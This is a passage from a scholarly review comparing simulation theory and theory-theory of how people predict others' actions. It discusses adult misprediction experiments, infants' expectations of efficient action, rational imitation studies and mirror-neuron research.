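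Much larger samples now cast doubt on the illusion of control itself. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, 399 people received a $0.50 bonus and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. Those who chose their number and those who received one at random both bet $0.21 on average, and the confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. The measure could detect the effect of a real advantage. In another experiment, people who could choose between numbers with different odds bet more than people who could not ($0.25 against $0.20), but choice made no difference when all the numbers had the same odds.

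Choice did seem to matter when participants estimated the chance that each of several boxes held a prize. With three boxes, participants who had picked their own gave it a 35.6% chance on average, while those who had been given one said 32.1%. Klusowski and colleagues attribute this to a minority who thought from the start that one box was luckier and picked it if they could. Choosers never gave their favourite box a higher chance than other participants gave theirs, as they should have if choosing had created the illusion.

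These results don't refute Langer's finding that buyers wanted more money for tickets they had chosen, because Klusowski and colleagues measured bets and beliefs rather than selling prices. They suggest two other reasons for her result. Her tickets featured different football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. People may also have expected to feel worse about selling a winning ticket if they had chosen it themselves. Either explanation would make the observers' misprediction more puzzling for theory-theory, since folk psychology surely includes the knowledge that people have favourites and dread regret.

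### Mugs, pens and the ownership effect

People often value a thing more once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. Nichols and colleagues used it as further evidence against simulation, citing an experiment by George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler. Students in a university class examined a mug with the school's logo. About half of them imagined owning one and wrote down the price they would accept for it. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, people predicted an average of $3.73 but then demanded $5.40. Those who had made no prediction demanded $6.46.

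Here the observer and the target are the same person, so their decision processes cannot differ. A simulation theorist has to say that the inputs were wrong, presumably because imagining ownership does not produce the attachment that comes with owning something. Nichols and colleagues reply that if people cannot accurately imagine owning a mug they have just been looking at, it is hard to see why everyday predictions are so often correct. But most everyday predictions don't depend on a difference of a dollar or two. Someone who underestimates how much an owner values the mug could still predict correctly that the owner won't give it away.

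Lottery tickets were again an exception. Bar-Hillel and Neter gave students either tickets or pens and offered them a small payment to swap for another of the same kind. Over 90% swapped their pens, but fewer than half swapped their tickets. The experiments ruled out the possibility that students overestimated their own ticket's chances. The remaining explanation was regret, because a student who swaps a ticket may later learn that it won, which cannot happen with a pen.

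Observers seem to understand how owning a lottery ticket changes what it is worth to people. In *Real and hypothetical endowment effects when exchanging lottery tickets*, Kogler, Kühberger and Gilhofer (2013) had one group of participants inspect a numbered ticket that belonged to them and another group inspect a ticket that did not. Both groups then decided whether to play with that ticket or exchange it for a different one. People valued the ticket significantly more when they owned it. Other participants, who only imagined the situation, correctly predicted this difference both for themselves and for other people. The results for mugs were ambiguous.

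Kogler and colleagues' result shows that people can predict at least one effect of ownership, so the error with the mugs does not extend to every case. Perhaps observers find regret easier to imagine, or to reason about, than attachment. The result doesn't prove that anyone simulated, because observers could have either imagined the regret or known that people hate to give away a winning ticket.

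### Observers who see one condition or both

Theory-theory can accommodate success and failure equally well, so counting prediction errors does little to decide between it and simulation theory. In 1999, Perner and colleagues proposed comparing observers who see only one condition of an experiment with observers who see both side by side. Observers who use a theory about the factor that differs should predict better when they see both conditions, because the comparison draws attention to that factor. Observers who simulate should not benefit, and may do worse, because they have to imagine being in the position of people who saw only one condition.

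Perner and colleagues asked observers to predict people's estimates of quantities such as the area of Brazil, showing them either both conditions together or only one. The length of the response scale influences people's answers, and observers predicted this influence more strongly when they saw the two scales together, which suggests that they used a theory. A suitable scale also makes people's estimates much more realistic than their free estimates, which tend to be wildly wrong. Observers predicted this improvement more strongly when they saw only one condition, which suggests that they used simulation.

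The method tests how predictions change with the presentation, so a gap in the observers' theory cannot explain the result. Either inference could still be wrong. Seeing both scales might show a simulator which feature to include in the pretence. Observers who see a free estimate next to a constrained one might decide that a sensible person would answer both alike, which would weaken their prediction even if they were applying a theory. The results make it hard to assign whole kinds of prediction to one process. Stich and Nichols had proposed that people might simulate how others form beliefs, though not how they choose actions. Both of these biases concern beliefs, but one result suggests that observers use a theory and the other suggests that they simulate.

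### The wrong bead, the obedient volunteer and the selfish spouse

Saxe revived the argument from error with evidence that avoids the problem with the lottery tickets. Some of it comes from a 1996 experiment by Ted Ruffman. A four-year-old and an adult sit in front of two dishes, one with red and green beads and the other with only yellow beads. Both see someone move a bead from the red and green dish into an opaque bag, but only the child knows that the bead is green. When the experimenter asks what colour the adult thinks it is, most children say red.

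Saxe concludes that the children were applying a false rule, that someone who doesn't know something must be wrong about it. If they had made the egocentric error of attributing their own knowledge to the adult, they would have said green, and if they had simulated the adult's position accurately, they would have said that the adult does not know. They were not guessing at random either, as none of them said yellow. A simulation theorist who says that the children had the wrong inputs must also explain why the inputs were wrong in just this way.

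Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, offer such an explanation. To simulate the adult, the child has to ignore the fact that the bead is green. That leaves red and green as possibilities, but the child is still suppressing "green" when the time comes to answer, so red is the only answer left. On this account, the children have difficulty suppressing a fact selectively, and they should get better as their mental control improves. Both explanations fit what Ruffman found. Researchers could test between them by comparing the error with the same children's performance on other tasks that require holding back an answer, because a false rule would give no reason to expect a close connection.

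Saxe's main example of misprediction in adults is that they expect other people to be more rational than those people really are, an error that researchers have since found in language models too. People expect beliefs to follow from a fairly dispassionate look at the facts, and are surprised by experiments in which they don't. One such experiment is Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a learner what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Of 40 volunteers, 26 continued to the highest level. Short and Riggs report that when Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale students, none of them expected more than 3% to go that far. The students' error was large, but it isn't clearly about rationality, since they may simply have expected people to be kinder.

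A better example is that people often keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In a study by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants tried to distinguish real suicide notes from invented ones, and the researchers told them they were unusually good or bad at it. The researchers then explained that the scores were bogus, but participants still believed in their ability or lack of it. When Stich and Nichols asked students to predict this outcome, the students were more often wrong than right. Many assumed that people would drop a belief once they learned it had no basis.

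An observer who uses the rationality principle would make this mistake. But people's predictions about others are not always so generous. In 1999 Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives separately how responsible each was for good and bad events in their marriage, and what they thought their spouse would say. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, yet they expected their spouses to take more of the credit and less of the blame. Undergraduates who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

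Such cynicism is as much a problem for a pure rationality principle as for simulation. Under Dennett's rule about beliefs, each spouse should have expected the other to answer reasonably fairly. The assumption of efficiency doesn't imply that a spouse wants to look good. A defender could add that desire, which would make claiming the credit efficient, but the observers did not attribute it to themselves. According to Short and Riggs, 83% of the undergraduates explained at least one of their predictions by saying that people slant their answers in their own favour, a folk-psychological belief that was false here.

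In a short reply to Saxe the same year, Goldman and Natalie Sebanz pointed out that simulation theory comes in more forms than the one she attacked, and that errors can also support it, since it predicts egocentric errors. Jason Mitchell, in another reply, called the choice between simulation and theory a false dichotomy. Both replies make fair points, but neither explains the errors in the bead and spouse studies. Saxe herself accepts that a hybrid could explain all the errors, with the observer's theory of mind helping to set up the simulation, although such an account loses the simplicity that made simulation attractive. Nichols and Stich had by then partly withdrawn their own argument, and Saxe disagreed with them about that as well.

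Short and Riggs try to explain the adults' errors without a hybrid, proposing that observers often leave other people's biases out of their simulations because they don't feel what the targets feel. Milgram's volunteers were under pressure from a man giving stern orders, and some laughed nervously or had seizures, whereas the Yale students were thinking calmly about a description. The participants who judged the suicide notes had reason to feel proud or disappointed. People who watched that experiment through a one-way mirror also went on believing in the participants' supposed abilities after learning that the scores were bogus.

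This is a reasonable account of why calm observers underestimate emotional people. The observers behind the mirror provide weaker evidence than they seem to, because they shared the bias and nobody asked them to predict it. Distance wasn't the whole problem in Milgram's laboratory either, since hidden observers who watched the volunteers live still could not believe what they were seeing. The findings about married couples are harder to explain. Short and Riggs suggest that people claim too much responsibility for good and bad events alike because they remember their own actions more easily than their spouse's, and that observers fail to simulate this. That would explain why observers didn't expect people to accept so much blame, but not why they expected selfishness, unless they already believed that people are selfish.

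### Predicting other people's gambles

Choices between gambles allow a more exact comparison, because there is a standard for what a dispassionate person would do. A 25% chance of winning €20 is worth €5 on average, so a risk-neutral person values the gamble and a certain €5 equally. But people tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, and they do the reverse with losses. Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others’ Preferences Under Risk*, found in four studies that people predict this pattern in others but expect them to be closer to risk-neutral than they actually are.

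Neither account, in its simplest form, predicts this error. If observers calculated the best action by its average payoff, they would predict risk neutrality, and if they ran their own decision process unchanged, they would predict the full pattern. Faro and Rottenstreich think that observers underestimate the emotions that risk arouses in other people. In support, they report that the size of the error varied with how empathetic people said they were. This explanation suits a simulation theorist, who can say that the observer's pretend feelings are weaker than real ones. A rationality theorist can say that observers start from the neutral answer and revise it too little. Observers who are unsure what a stranger will do might also hedge towards the middle.

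The error is not very stable. Hsee and Weber (1997) found that people expected others to be more willing than themselves to take risks, for both gains and losses, when the other person was abstract but not when the person was vivid. Li, Rohde and Wakker (2017), in *Improving one's choices by putting oneself in others' shoes*, used real payments and found predictions close to people's own choices, partly because each participant answered both kinds of question and stayed near their first answer. Looking only at first answers, 59% of those who began by choosing took a certain gain over a gamble, while 72% of those who began by predicting expected another participant to do so. For losses the figures were 17% and 28%. Predictions were therefore further from an even split than choices were for gains, and closer to it for losses, but neither difference is reliable with fewer than 60 people in each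 group.

In all these studies, researchers look for an error in prediction and then argue about its cause. Another approach is to disturb people's own choices and check whether their predictions change too, much as left neglect affects both seeing and imagining. Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, did this by showing one group mostly attractive gambles and another mostly poor ones, then giving both groups the same balanced set. A middling gamble looks worse after a run of good ones, so the first group should accept fewer middling gambles. If people use their own valuation to predict others' choices, the first group should also expect others to accept fewer.

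They did when they predicted an average person or someone who dislikes risk, but not when they predicted someone who likes risk. People's own willingness to gamble was related to their predictions in the same selective way. The correlations in the two groups were 0.24 and 0.29 for the average person, but 0.09 and 0.01 for the risk-lover. Stuchlý and colleagues conclude that people use their own decision process more for some targets than for others. People's greater similarity to the cautious target did not fully explain the difference.

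This is better evidence for simulation than any misprediction is against it, because the researchers produced the bias themselves, probably without the participants noticing. But when participants went on choosing for themselves, the two groups differed only slightly (p = .076), and the difference faded as the session continued. The effect on predictions about the average person was clearer, which is odd if it comes from a bias in people's own choices. The exposure may also have changed how good the gambles looked. An observer who reasoned about what a sensible person would accept would then be using distorted values, like the observer who judged hills by their own bad knee.

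## Infants' expectation of efficient action, 1995–2013

### The jumping circle

Adults' mistakes don't show whether people begin life assuming that others act efficiently or learn to assume it. Infants have had much less time to learn. By the early 1990s, some psychologists thought that infants understood intentions before their first birthday, because infants can tell agents from other objects and use gestures to get what they want. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) replied that simpler processes could explain both abilities, and proposed a stricter test in which infants would have to expect the most rational action in a situation they had not seen before.

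The studies used habituation, in which researchers show an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant loses interest, then change something and time how long the infant looks. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect.

The twelve-month-olds in this experiment watched a computer animation of a small circle and a large circle with a rectangle between them. The small circle repeatedly jumped over the rectangle and touched the large circle until the infants looked away. The researchers then removed the rectangle and showed each infant two new events. In one, the small circle made the same jump over empty space. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked significantly longer at the jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest. If they had simply preferred novelty, they would have looked longer at the straight path, because the jump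 was already familiar.

To test whether infants simply find a jump over nothing more interesting to watch, the researchers habituated a control group to an animation in which the rectangle stood behind the small circle, and the small circle jumped even though nothing blocked its way. These infants then saw the same two test events as the others and looked equally long at both. The researchers argued that the control infants could not make sense of the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, so they had no particular expectation about what the small circle would do next.

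### What counts as efficient

David and Ann Premack criticised this interpretation in 1997 and suggested that infants recognise when an agent makes an "appropriate" change in how it pursues a goal. Gergely and Csibra replied in a paper that shares its main title, *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, with their later one. They argued that the Premacks had restated the rationality principle in vaguer words, and that infants could pass the Premacks' own test for goal attribution by simpler means. The first point seems right, since it is hard to explain why the straight path is appropriate once the rectangle has gone without saying that it takes less effort.

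The psychologist Paul Harris objected more specifically that in these animations the efficient action is always the shortest route, so infants might expect agents to take the shortest route and know nothing about efficiency in general. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, Gergely describes an experiment that separates these possibilities. Twelve-month-olds watched a rectangle crawl like a worm towards a circle on the far side of a wall. The wall had one gap, which was sometimes wide and sometimes so narrow that the rectangle had to squeeze through. In the test, the wall had two gaps, a narrow one on the straight line to the circle and a wide one that required a detour but no squeezing. Infants looked longer when the rectangle squeezed through the narrow gap, as they would if they expected it to save effort rather than distance.

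A control group had seen the same crawling and squeezing, but with the upper part of the wall missing, so the rectangle could have gone round. In the test, these infants showed the opposite pattern, looking longer when it took the easy detour. The difference between the groups was significant (p < .01), but the study had only about 40 infants, and Csibra, Gergely and their colleagues presented it as a conference poster in 1998. Gergely suggests that the control infants either decided that this rectangle had a habit of squeezing or assumed it had a reason they couldn't see.

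Either explanation is possible, but the rationality principle implies neither. The control infants in the jumping-circle experiment had also watched an agent act inefficiently, and they formed no expectation. A complete theory would have to explain when infants stop looking for a goal and when they suppose that a wasteful action has a hidden purpose.

Csibra and Gergely also answer Harris that a path can only be the shortest relative to an end point, so an infant who expects the shortest path has already linked the movement to an end point. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that infants see goals in these events. It does not show that infants compare actions by their effort, which only the squeezing experiment tests directly.

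### Which things have goals

Several theorists, including David Premack, had proposed that infants attribute goals only to things that start moving by themselves. Others thought that infants first attribute goals to people, whom they recognise by their faces, hands and ways of moving. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, disagreed with both. In their first experiment, nine-month-olds reacted to the pointless jump much as twelve-month-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. In the second, they removed the signs that the shape was moving under its own power, and infants still expected it to act efficiently. A third experiment ruled out the possibility that infants assumed the shape was an agent because they had seen another object behave like one.

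The researchers concluded that infants attribute a goal to anything whose movements they can interpret as efficient, without first identifying it as an agent. Self-propelled movement still helps. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, report that infants don't require it at first but quickly come to expect it of things with goals.

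Infants seem to apply the same reasoning to human hands. In an experiment published in 2000 by Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville, twelve-month-olds watched a hand touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy. The researchers then swapped the toys. Infants looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy, than when it touched the other box, which now held the original toy. Another group had seen the same movements with the toys in front of the boxes, so opening a box did not help to get a toy. These infants did not seem to expect the hand to follow the toy to the other box.

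These results don't show whether the expectation is innate. A nine-month-old has spent months watching people walk straight to things and go round furniture only when it is in the way. Infants might have learned from this that moving things don't take detours without an obstacle. Gergely acknowledged that some AI researchers had responded to his experiments by training neural networks that they claimed reproduced the infants' behaviour without any built-in concept of a goal or of efficiency. He thought the networks had not succeeded, but that it was worth finding out how far such a system could get. A network that did succeed would show that the expectation can be learned from examples, but not whether the network had learned something like the rationality principle or a set of narrower regularities that happen to fit these animations.

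Younger infants have had less time to learn. Gredebäck and Melinder (2011), in *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants*, showed twelve infants films of one woman feeding another a piece of banana, and measured whether the infants' pupils widened, which can be a sign of increased attention. In two of the films, the feeder put the banana on the back of the other woman's hand, and the other woman leaned forward and ate it. A barrier blocked the way to her mouth in one of these films and stood out of the way in the other. The infants' pupils widened more when the barrier was out of the way and the feeder had no good reason to use the hand (p = .03).

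Gredebäck and Melinder had also predicted a difference between feeding the mouth and feeding the hand when there was no barrier, but the four-month-olds showed none. The barrier may have drawn their attention to what the feeder could and couldn't do, or they may have thought she wanted to put the food in the hand. Only two of the infants had ever eaten from a spoon, so they could hardly have learned what to expect by being spoon-fed themselves. But most had watched other people eat, on average nearly twice a day. Gredebäck and Melinder leave open whether the infants had learned from watching efficient actions or had an expectation that did not depend on experience.

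### Three elements, any one of which can be missing

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that an observer who takes the teleological stance can work out any one of three elements (the action, the goal and the physical constraints) from the other two. For example, someone who knows that a friend wants wine and that the bottle is corked can predict that the friend will use a corkscrew. Someone who sees the friend drive a corkscrew into the bottle can infer that the friend wants what is inside. Someone who knows that the friend wants the wine, and sees the corkscrew but not the bottle's neck, can infer that there is a cork.

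The original experiment tested only whether infants could infer a new action. Csibra, Gergely and two colleagues tested the other two inferences in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (2003).

| What twelve-month-olds saw | What they had to infer | What they looked at longer |
|---|---|---|
| A circle jumping a barrier, and then no barrier | The new action | The old jump |
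| A large ball following a small one out of view | The unseen goal | The large ball passing the small one without stopping |
| A ball jumping over an area hidden by a screen | The unseen obstacle | Empty space behind the screen |

In the experiment on unseen goals, the small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers. The large ball could not fit, so it went round, and both left the visible part of the scene without infants seeing one catch the other. Some infants were then shown the hidden part, where the small ball stopped and the large one either caught it or went past. For others, the researchers widened the gap so that both balls could fit. These infants looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it followed the small ball through the gap. The results from both groups make sense if the infants had worked out that the large ball was trying to catch the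 small one.

The result with the hidden obstacle is more striking because the empty space behind the screen was physically ordinary, and was surprising only to an observer who expected the ball to have had a reason to jump. Nine-month-olds failed both tests, although infants of that age had passed the original one. Infants may be able to judge whether an action is efficient before they can infer something they haven't seen.

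Wagner and Carey (2005), in *12-Month-Old Infants Represent Probable Endings of Motion Events*, repeated the chase experiment with two improvements. They equalized the amount of movement in the two endings, because the ending in which the large ball went past had originally contained more, which might have held infants' attention. They also showed a second group the same endings after a beginning in which the large ball wasn't chasing anything. The 20 infants who had seen a chase looked at the passing ending for an average of 14.59 seconds and at the catching ending for 11.03. The 23 who had not seen a chase showed no preference.

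This is only weak confirmation. The difference in the first group was significant on a one-tailed test (p = .035) but would not have been on a two-tailed one, and the difference between the two groups was not reliable. Wagner and Carey call the ability fragile. In an unpublished follow-up, the large ball trailed the small one closely but never gained on it, and infants showed no preference between the endings. So infants may need to see the gap closing before they expect a capture, and some may simply have expected the gap to keep closing.

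### From goals to desires

The 1995 study took its title from Dennett's intentional stance, but Gergely and Csibra soon concluded that their experiments did not show that infants attribute beliefs or desires. An adult might say that the circle *wanted* to touch the other one and *thought* the rectangle was solid, but the infants needed to consider only where the large circle was and whether the rectangle was solid. Csibra adds that leaving out mental states requires less computation. (Perner's later use of the word "teleology", for a theory about the reasons people have to act, is different.)

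Csibra and Gergely illustrate the contrast with two answers to the riddle of why the chicken crossed the road. It crossed to get to the other side, or it crossed because it wanted to be on the other side. The first answer explains the crossing by a later state of the world, and the second by an earlier state of the chicken. Yet people judge the second answer in much the same way as the first. They ask whether crossing the road was sensible given the chicken's desire, not whether the desire was necessary to make the chicken move.

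Csibra and Gergely think that reasoning about beliefs and desires grows out of the teleological stance. On their account, the child at first explains actions by goals and constraints that are, or could become, part of the real world. Later the child learns to consider goals and constraints that exist only from the agent's point of view. The child treats these goals as desires and these constraints as beliefs, but still assumes that the agent acts efficiently. Csibra and Gergely compare this extension to the way mathematicians introduced imaginary numbers so that every real number would have a square root. It allows the child to make sense of pretence and of actions based on false beliefs. It also gives the child new ways to influence people, such as stopping someone by telling them something instead of getting in their way.

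The two kinds of explanation could be related in other ways. They might be independent, but then it would be a coincidence that people who accept one answer about the chicken usually accept the other. Infants might also have a theory of mind from the start and use goals and constraints as a shortcut that works because most beliefs are true. Or they might understand intentions first, notice that actions usually end as the agent intended, and then begin to explain actions by their outcomes.

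In 1998, Csibra and Gergely argued against the last possibility mainly on the grounds that nine-month-olds already expected efficient action, while nobody had found signs of reasoning about mental causes at that age. That argument has since weakened. In their later chapter, they accept evidence that seven-month-olds register what other people believe, but say it is unclear whether infants under one can use this to judge whether an action is efficient. If the evidence is right, the two abilities may develop side by side and combine in the second year.

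To test the shortcut idea, Csibra and Gergely proposed studying autistic children, who often struggle to attribute beliefs. If infants' expectations about goals depend on a theory of mind, these children should struggle with goals too. Nobody had given them the jumping-circle test, but Csibra later cited two studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes just as others do. This supports the view that people can attribute goals without fully understanding beliefs. But evidence from later in life doesn't prove that infants learn to attribute goals before they develop a theory of mind.

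### Head or hand

Looking times can show that an infant noticed something odd without showing how the infant interpreted it. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006) point out in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* that infants could react to a needless detour simply because they can tell normal from abnormal behaviour. Imitation offers a different kind of evidence because infants have to act on what they have seen.

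The best-known experiment builds on one by Andrew Meltzoff, who showed 14-month-olds an adult lighting up a box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. A week later, 67% of them did the same, compared with none of the infants in a group that hadn't seen the demonstration. Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király wondered why infants would copy such an awkward method when they could use their hands. They thought the infants might have noticed that the adult's hands were free and assumed that she had a reason for using her head.

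In the 2002 version by Gergely and his colleagues, the adult pretended to be cold and wrapped a blanket round her shoulders before touching the lamp with her head. Some infants saw her do this with her hands resting on the table beside the lamp, while others saw her do it when she needed both hands to hold the blanket. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own heads, compared with 21% when she was holding the blanket. The researchers concluded that infants saw the blanket as a constraint on the adult but not on themselves, so they chose the method that was efficient in their own situation.

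The percentages come from small groups, nine infants out of 13 and three out of 14, and the difference would not have been significant if two of the nine had used only their hands. All the infants in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands at least once, and those who used their heads always used their hands first. By then they knew that the easier method worked, so they can't have thought that using their heads was the only way to switch on the lamp. Gergely suggests that they were trying to find out what was so good about the adult's method.

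Schwier and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32 twelve-month-olds with a different task. An adult walked a toy dog up to a house and made it jump in through the chimney. The front door was shut during the demonstration for half the infants and open for the other half, but it was always open when the infants took their turn. When the adult could have used the door but chose not to, 13 of 16 infants put the dog down the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of 16 when the door had been shut.

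Almost all of this difference came from the second of two trials, and the groups did not differ significantly on the first. Schwier and colleagues conclude that one-year-olds understand intentions as choices between plans, which goes further than Gergely's claim that infants evaluate the efficiency of an action. The data do not require the stronger conclusion, because an infant could compare the door with the chimney in each situation without thinking about what the adult intended.

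Other researchers doubted that infants in the lamp experiment were assessing anyone's reasons. Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that infants copy an action when they can map it onto movements they are able to make. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a lamp with their head needs to put their hands on the table for support. The adult whose hands were free also had them on the table, so infants could match her posture to their own, but they could not do this when she was holding a blanket. Paulus and colleagues varied the ease of this match separately from the efficiency of the action, and concluded that the match mattered more.

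In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues propose that a woman clutching a blanket distracts infants, who may look at the blanket and miss what she does with her head. When they changed how noticeable the surroundings were, the pattern of imitation was the opposite of what the rational account predicts.

Together these findings make the lamp experiment poor evidence for the rationality principle. Paulus's explanation applies less well to the dog experiment, because infants moved the dog with their hands in both conditions and did not have to copy anyone's posture. But the newly opened door may have attracted their attention, which would also make them more likely to use it.

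Csibra and Gergely's explanation of imitation changed as well. In 2013, they and Király reported that 14-month-olds copied an odd, arbitrary method only if the adult had addressed them during the demonstration. They proposed that infants treat such a demonstration as a lesson in how people do things, and so may copy an action that looks inefficient. Infants' imitation therefore seems to depend on communication as well as efficiency, and it provides less evidence about how they predict actions than the looking-time experiments do.

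### Planning for a circle

Simulation seems poorly suited to predicting the actions of circles and rectangles. Csibra and Gergely (2007) write in *'Obsessed with goals'* that simulation relies on the assumption that the target has the same motor abilities and preferences as the observer. This is often true of other people, but it is false of a circle, which has no limbs. The infants also could not have jumped over the rectangle themselves.

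This is a strong argument against the idea that infants predict the circle's path by rehearsing its movements with their own motor systems, but a much weaker one against off-line simulation of a decision. An infant who wants a toy has to consider where the toy is, what is in the way and which movements are possible. If the infant has a planner that does this, it could work just as well with the circle's position, its goal and the movements the infant has seen it make. With the rectangle gone, the planner would choose the straight path, and the infant would expect the circle to take it. The infant would need to know some things about the circle, such as that it can jump, but every simulator needs such information to set up the pretence.

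A simulator could also make the other two inferences, by trying out different goals or obstacles until the planner produced the action the infant had seen, much as Gordon's observer does with the stranger in the restaurant. Infants may not attribute beliefs, but this doesn't count against simulation. A simulator who projects their own beliefs onto the target without adjustment uses the facts as they see them, just as an infant who takes the teleological stance does.

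Csibra and Gergely concede that teleological reasoning is hard to distinguish from simulation when the target is another person, because simulation is a natural way to find the most efficient action. Their claim that simulation cannot handle non-human targets holds only if observers have to simulate with their own bodily limits. The experiments with shapes therefore support the view that infants expect efficient action, but don't show whether infants work out that action with the same planning process they use for their own actions.

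One way to test whether infants predict actions using their own planning process would be to look for cases in which they plan badly but predict well. If an infant expects a circle to go round a barrier but fails to reach round one for a toy, the expectation could not come from the process that plans the infant's own reaching, unless the infant can plan the reach but not carry it out. Researchers have more often asked whether infants need experience of an action to interpret it. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, report that infants can interpret reaches without having reached for anything themselves.

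## Whether observers must be able to perform the action, 1998–2019

### Cells that fire for one's own grasp and another's

If observers predict actions by simulation, what they can do themselves might limit what they can predict. This idea gained support from the discovery of mirror neurons in monkeys by researchers in Parma in the early 1990s. These cells are in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, and they fire both when a monkey grasps a piece of food and when it sees someone else grasp one. Similarly, when a person watches a hand grasp an object, magnetic stimulation of their motor cortex produces a stronger response in the muscles they would use to grasp it themselves.

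In 1998 Vittorio Gallese, who had helped to discover mirror neurons, and Alvin Goldman argued that these neurons support simulation theory. In simulation theory, the observer goes through states that match the target's, whereas in theory-theory the observer only reasons about those states. Mirror neurons seem to give the observer a motor plan that matches the target's, and the observer normally doesn't carry it out, just as a simulator doesn't act on a pretend decision. Gallese and Goldman thought theory-theory gave no reason to expect such a match. They suggested that observers could also use the match to work backwards from an action to its goal, by trying out a goal and checking whether it would lead them to the same action. They claimed only that mirror neurons were a primitive version or evolutionary forerunner of such simulation.

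But theory-theory doesn't rule out the match. An observer might recognise a grasp by other means and then prepare to make one, much as people who recognise a tune may start to hum it. The match supports the simulation account only if it helps the observer understand or predict the action.

Giacomo Rizzolatti, Gallese and others later proposed the direct-matching hypothesis. It holds that seeing an action makes the observer's motor system "resonate" by activating the same movements, and that the observer understands the action because they know what happens when they do it themselves. This is a theory of motor simulation, in which the observer covertly copies the target's movements. It predicts that observers will do worse with actions they have never performed, and worse still with actions their bodies cannot perform.

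### Goal first, movement second

Csibra (2007), in *Action mirroring and action understanding*, proposes that an observer works out the goal of an action without the motor system, and then uses the motor system to generate movements that would achieve it. In his account, the motor activity helps to predict what the other person will do next. If direct matching is correct, the order is reversed, so when someone grasps an apple to bring it to their mouth and eat it, the observer's motor system copies the grip and works up from there to the goal of eating.

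Csibra's evidence comes largely from the conditions under which mirror neurons fire. They don't fire when an experimenter mimes a grasp with no object. When a hand reaches behind a screen, they fire only if the monkey knows there is food behind it, even though the visible movement is the same either way. About 60% of mirror neurons match observed and performed actions only loosely. One of these might fire both when the monkey grasps something by hand and when it sees someone grasp something with their mouth. In another study, monkeys spent two months watching people pick up food with sticks. Some neurons that were active when the monkeys took food by hand began to respond to the stick as well, although the monkeys never learned to use one.

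The timing also suggests prediction. Mirror neurons for grasping start to fire hundreds of milliseconds before the observed hand touches the object. When people watched someone bend and straighten a wrist rhythmically, the excitability of their own wrist muscles rose and fell at the same rate as the movement, but about 160 milliseconds ahead of it.

Csibra's best argument concerns an experiment that seemed to show that mirror neurons reveal intentions. Some neurons fired more when an experimenter grasped food to eat it, and others when he grasped an object to put it in a container. The researchers tried to make the two grasps look alike, so that only the object and the presence of a container would show what was coming. If they succeeded, the monkeys could not have discovered the intention by copying the grasp. The grasps may have differed slightly, as the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod suggested,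 but then the neurons may simply have responded to that difference, which would not show that the monkeys understood the intention. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that copying a movement leads to understanding it.

Csibra's account is harder to test than this suggests, because it can also explain close matches between observed and performed actions. Between 19% and 41% of mirror neurons, depending on the study, show such a match, down to the type of grip. On Csibra's account, this happens because an observer who generates a typical grasp from its goal will usually arrive at the same grip as the person being observed. Only a mismatch can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

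An experiment with adults fits his order of events. In *Perceptual teleology*, Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018) showed 85 people videos of an arm reaching for an object, either straight or in an arch. The hand vanished partway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen the fingertip. The researchers added or removed an obstacle to make the same movement efficient or inefficient. Participants placed the fingertip 8.7 pixels lower when the arm arched over nothing than when it arched over an obstacle. When the arm was heading straight for an obstacle, they placed it 5.7 pixels higher than when the way was clear. Both shifts were towards the efficient path. The obstacle made no such difference when participants judged the position of a static shape.

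The errors suggest that people work out an efficient path from the scene and that this affects where they see the hand. But the errors don't show how people work out the path, because an observer who planned the reach with their own motor system would arrive at the same one.

Csibra rejects motor simulation as a way to discover goals, but he thinks it is the most effective way to predict the movements of someone with a similar body once the observer has guessed the goal. His account is closer to Gallese and Goldman's original proposal, in which the observer tries out possible goals, than to direct matching.

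### Three ways to connect an action with a goal

Predicting an action from a goal is difficult because most goals can be reached in many ways. A friend who wants coffee could, in principle, start by planting a coffee bush. Inferring a goal from an action is no easier, since a friend who pours water into a cup might want to drink it, empty the bottle or cool the cup. Observers can narrow down the possibilities only by assuming something about how people act. Csibra and Gergely compare three mechanisms by the assumption each relies on.

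| Mechanism | Assumption | Cases it handles | Cases it does not handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned action-effect links | People get the same result in the same way as before | Routine actions, very quickly | New actions, or a situation that rules out the usual one |
| Simulation | The target has the observer's motor limits and preferences | New actions by people like the observer | Non-human targets, actions the observer can't perform, unfamiliar goals |
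| Teleological reasoning | The target acts efficiently | New actions, unfamiliar goals and non-human targets | Cases where the observer doesn't know the relevant constraints, or has little time |

If a friend needs water for the coffee machine and the tap is not working, an observer who relies on learned associations will still expect the friend to go to the tap. An observer who uses simulation imagines what they would do in the friend's place, and may predict that the friend will use bottled water. An observer who looks for the most efficient action can make the same prediction.

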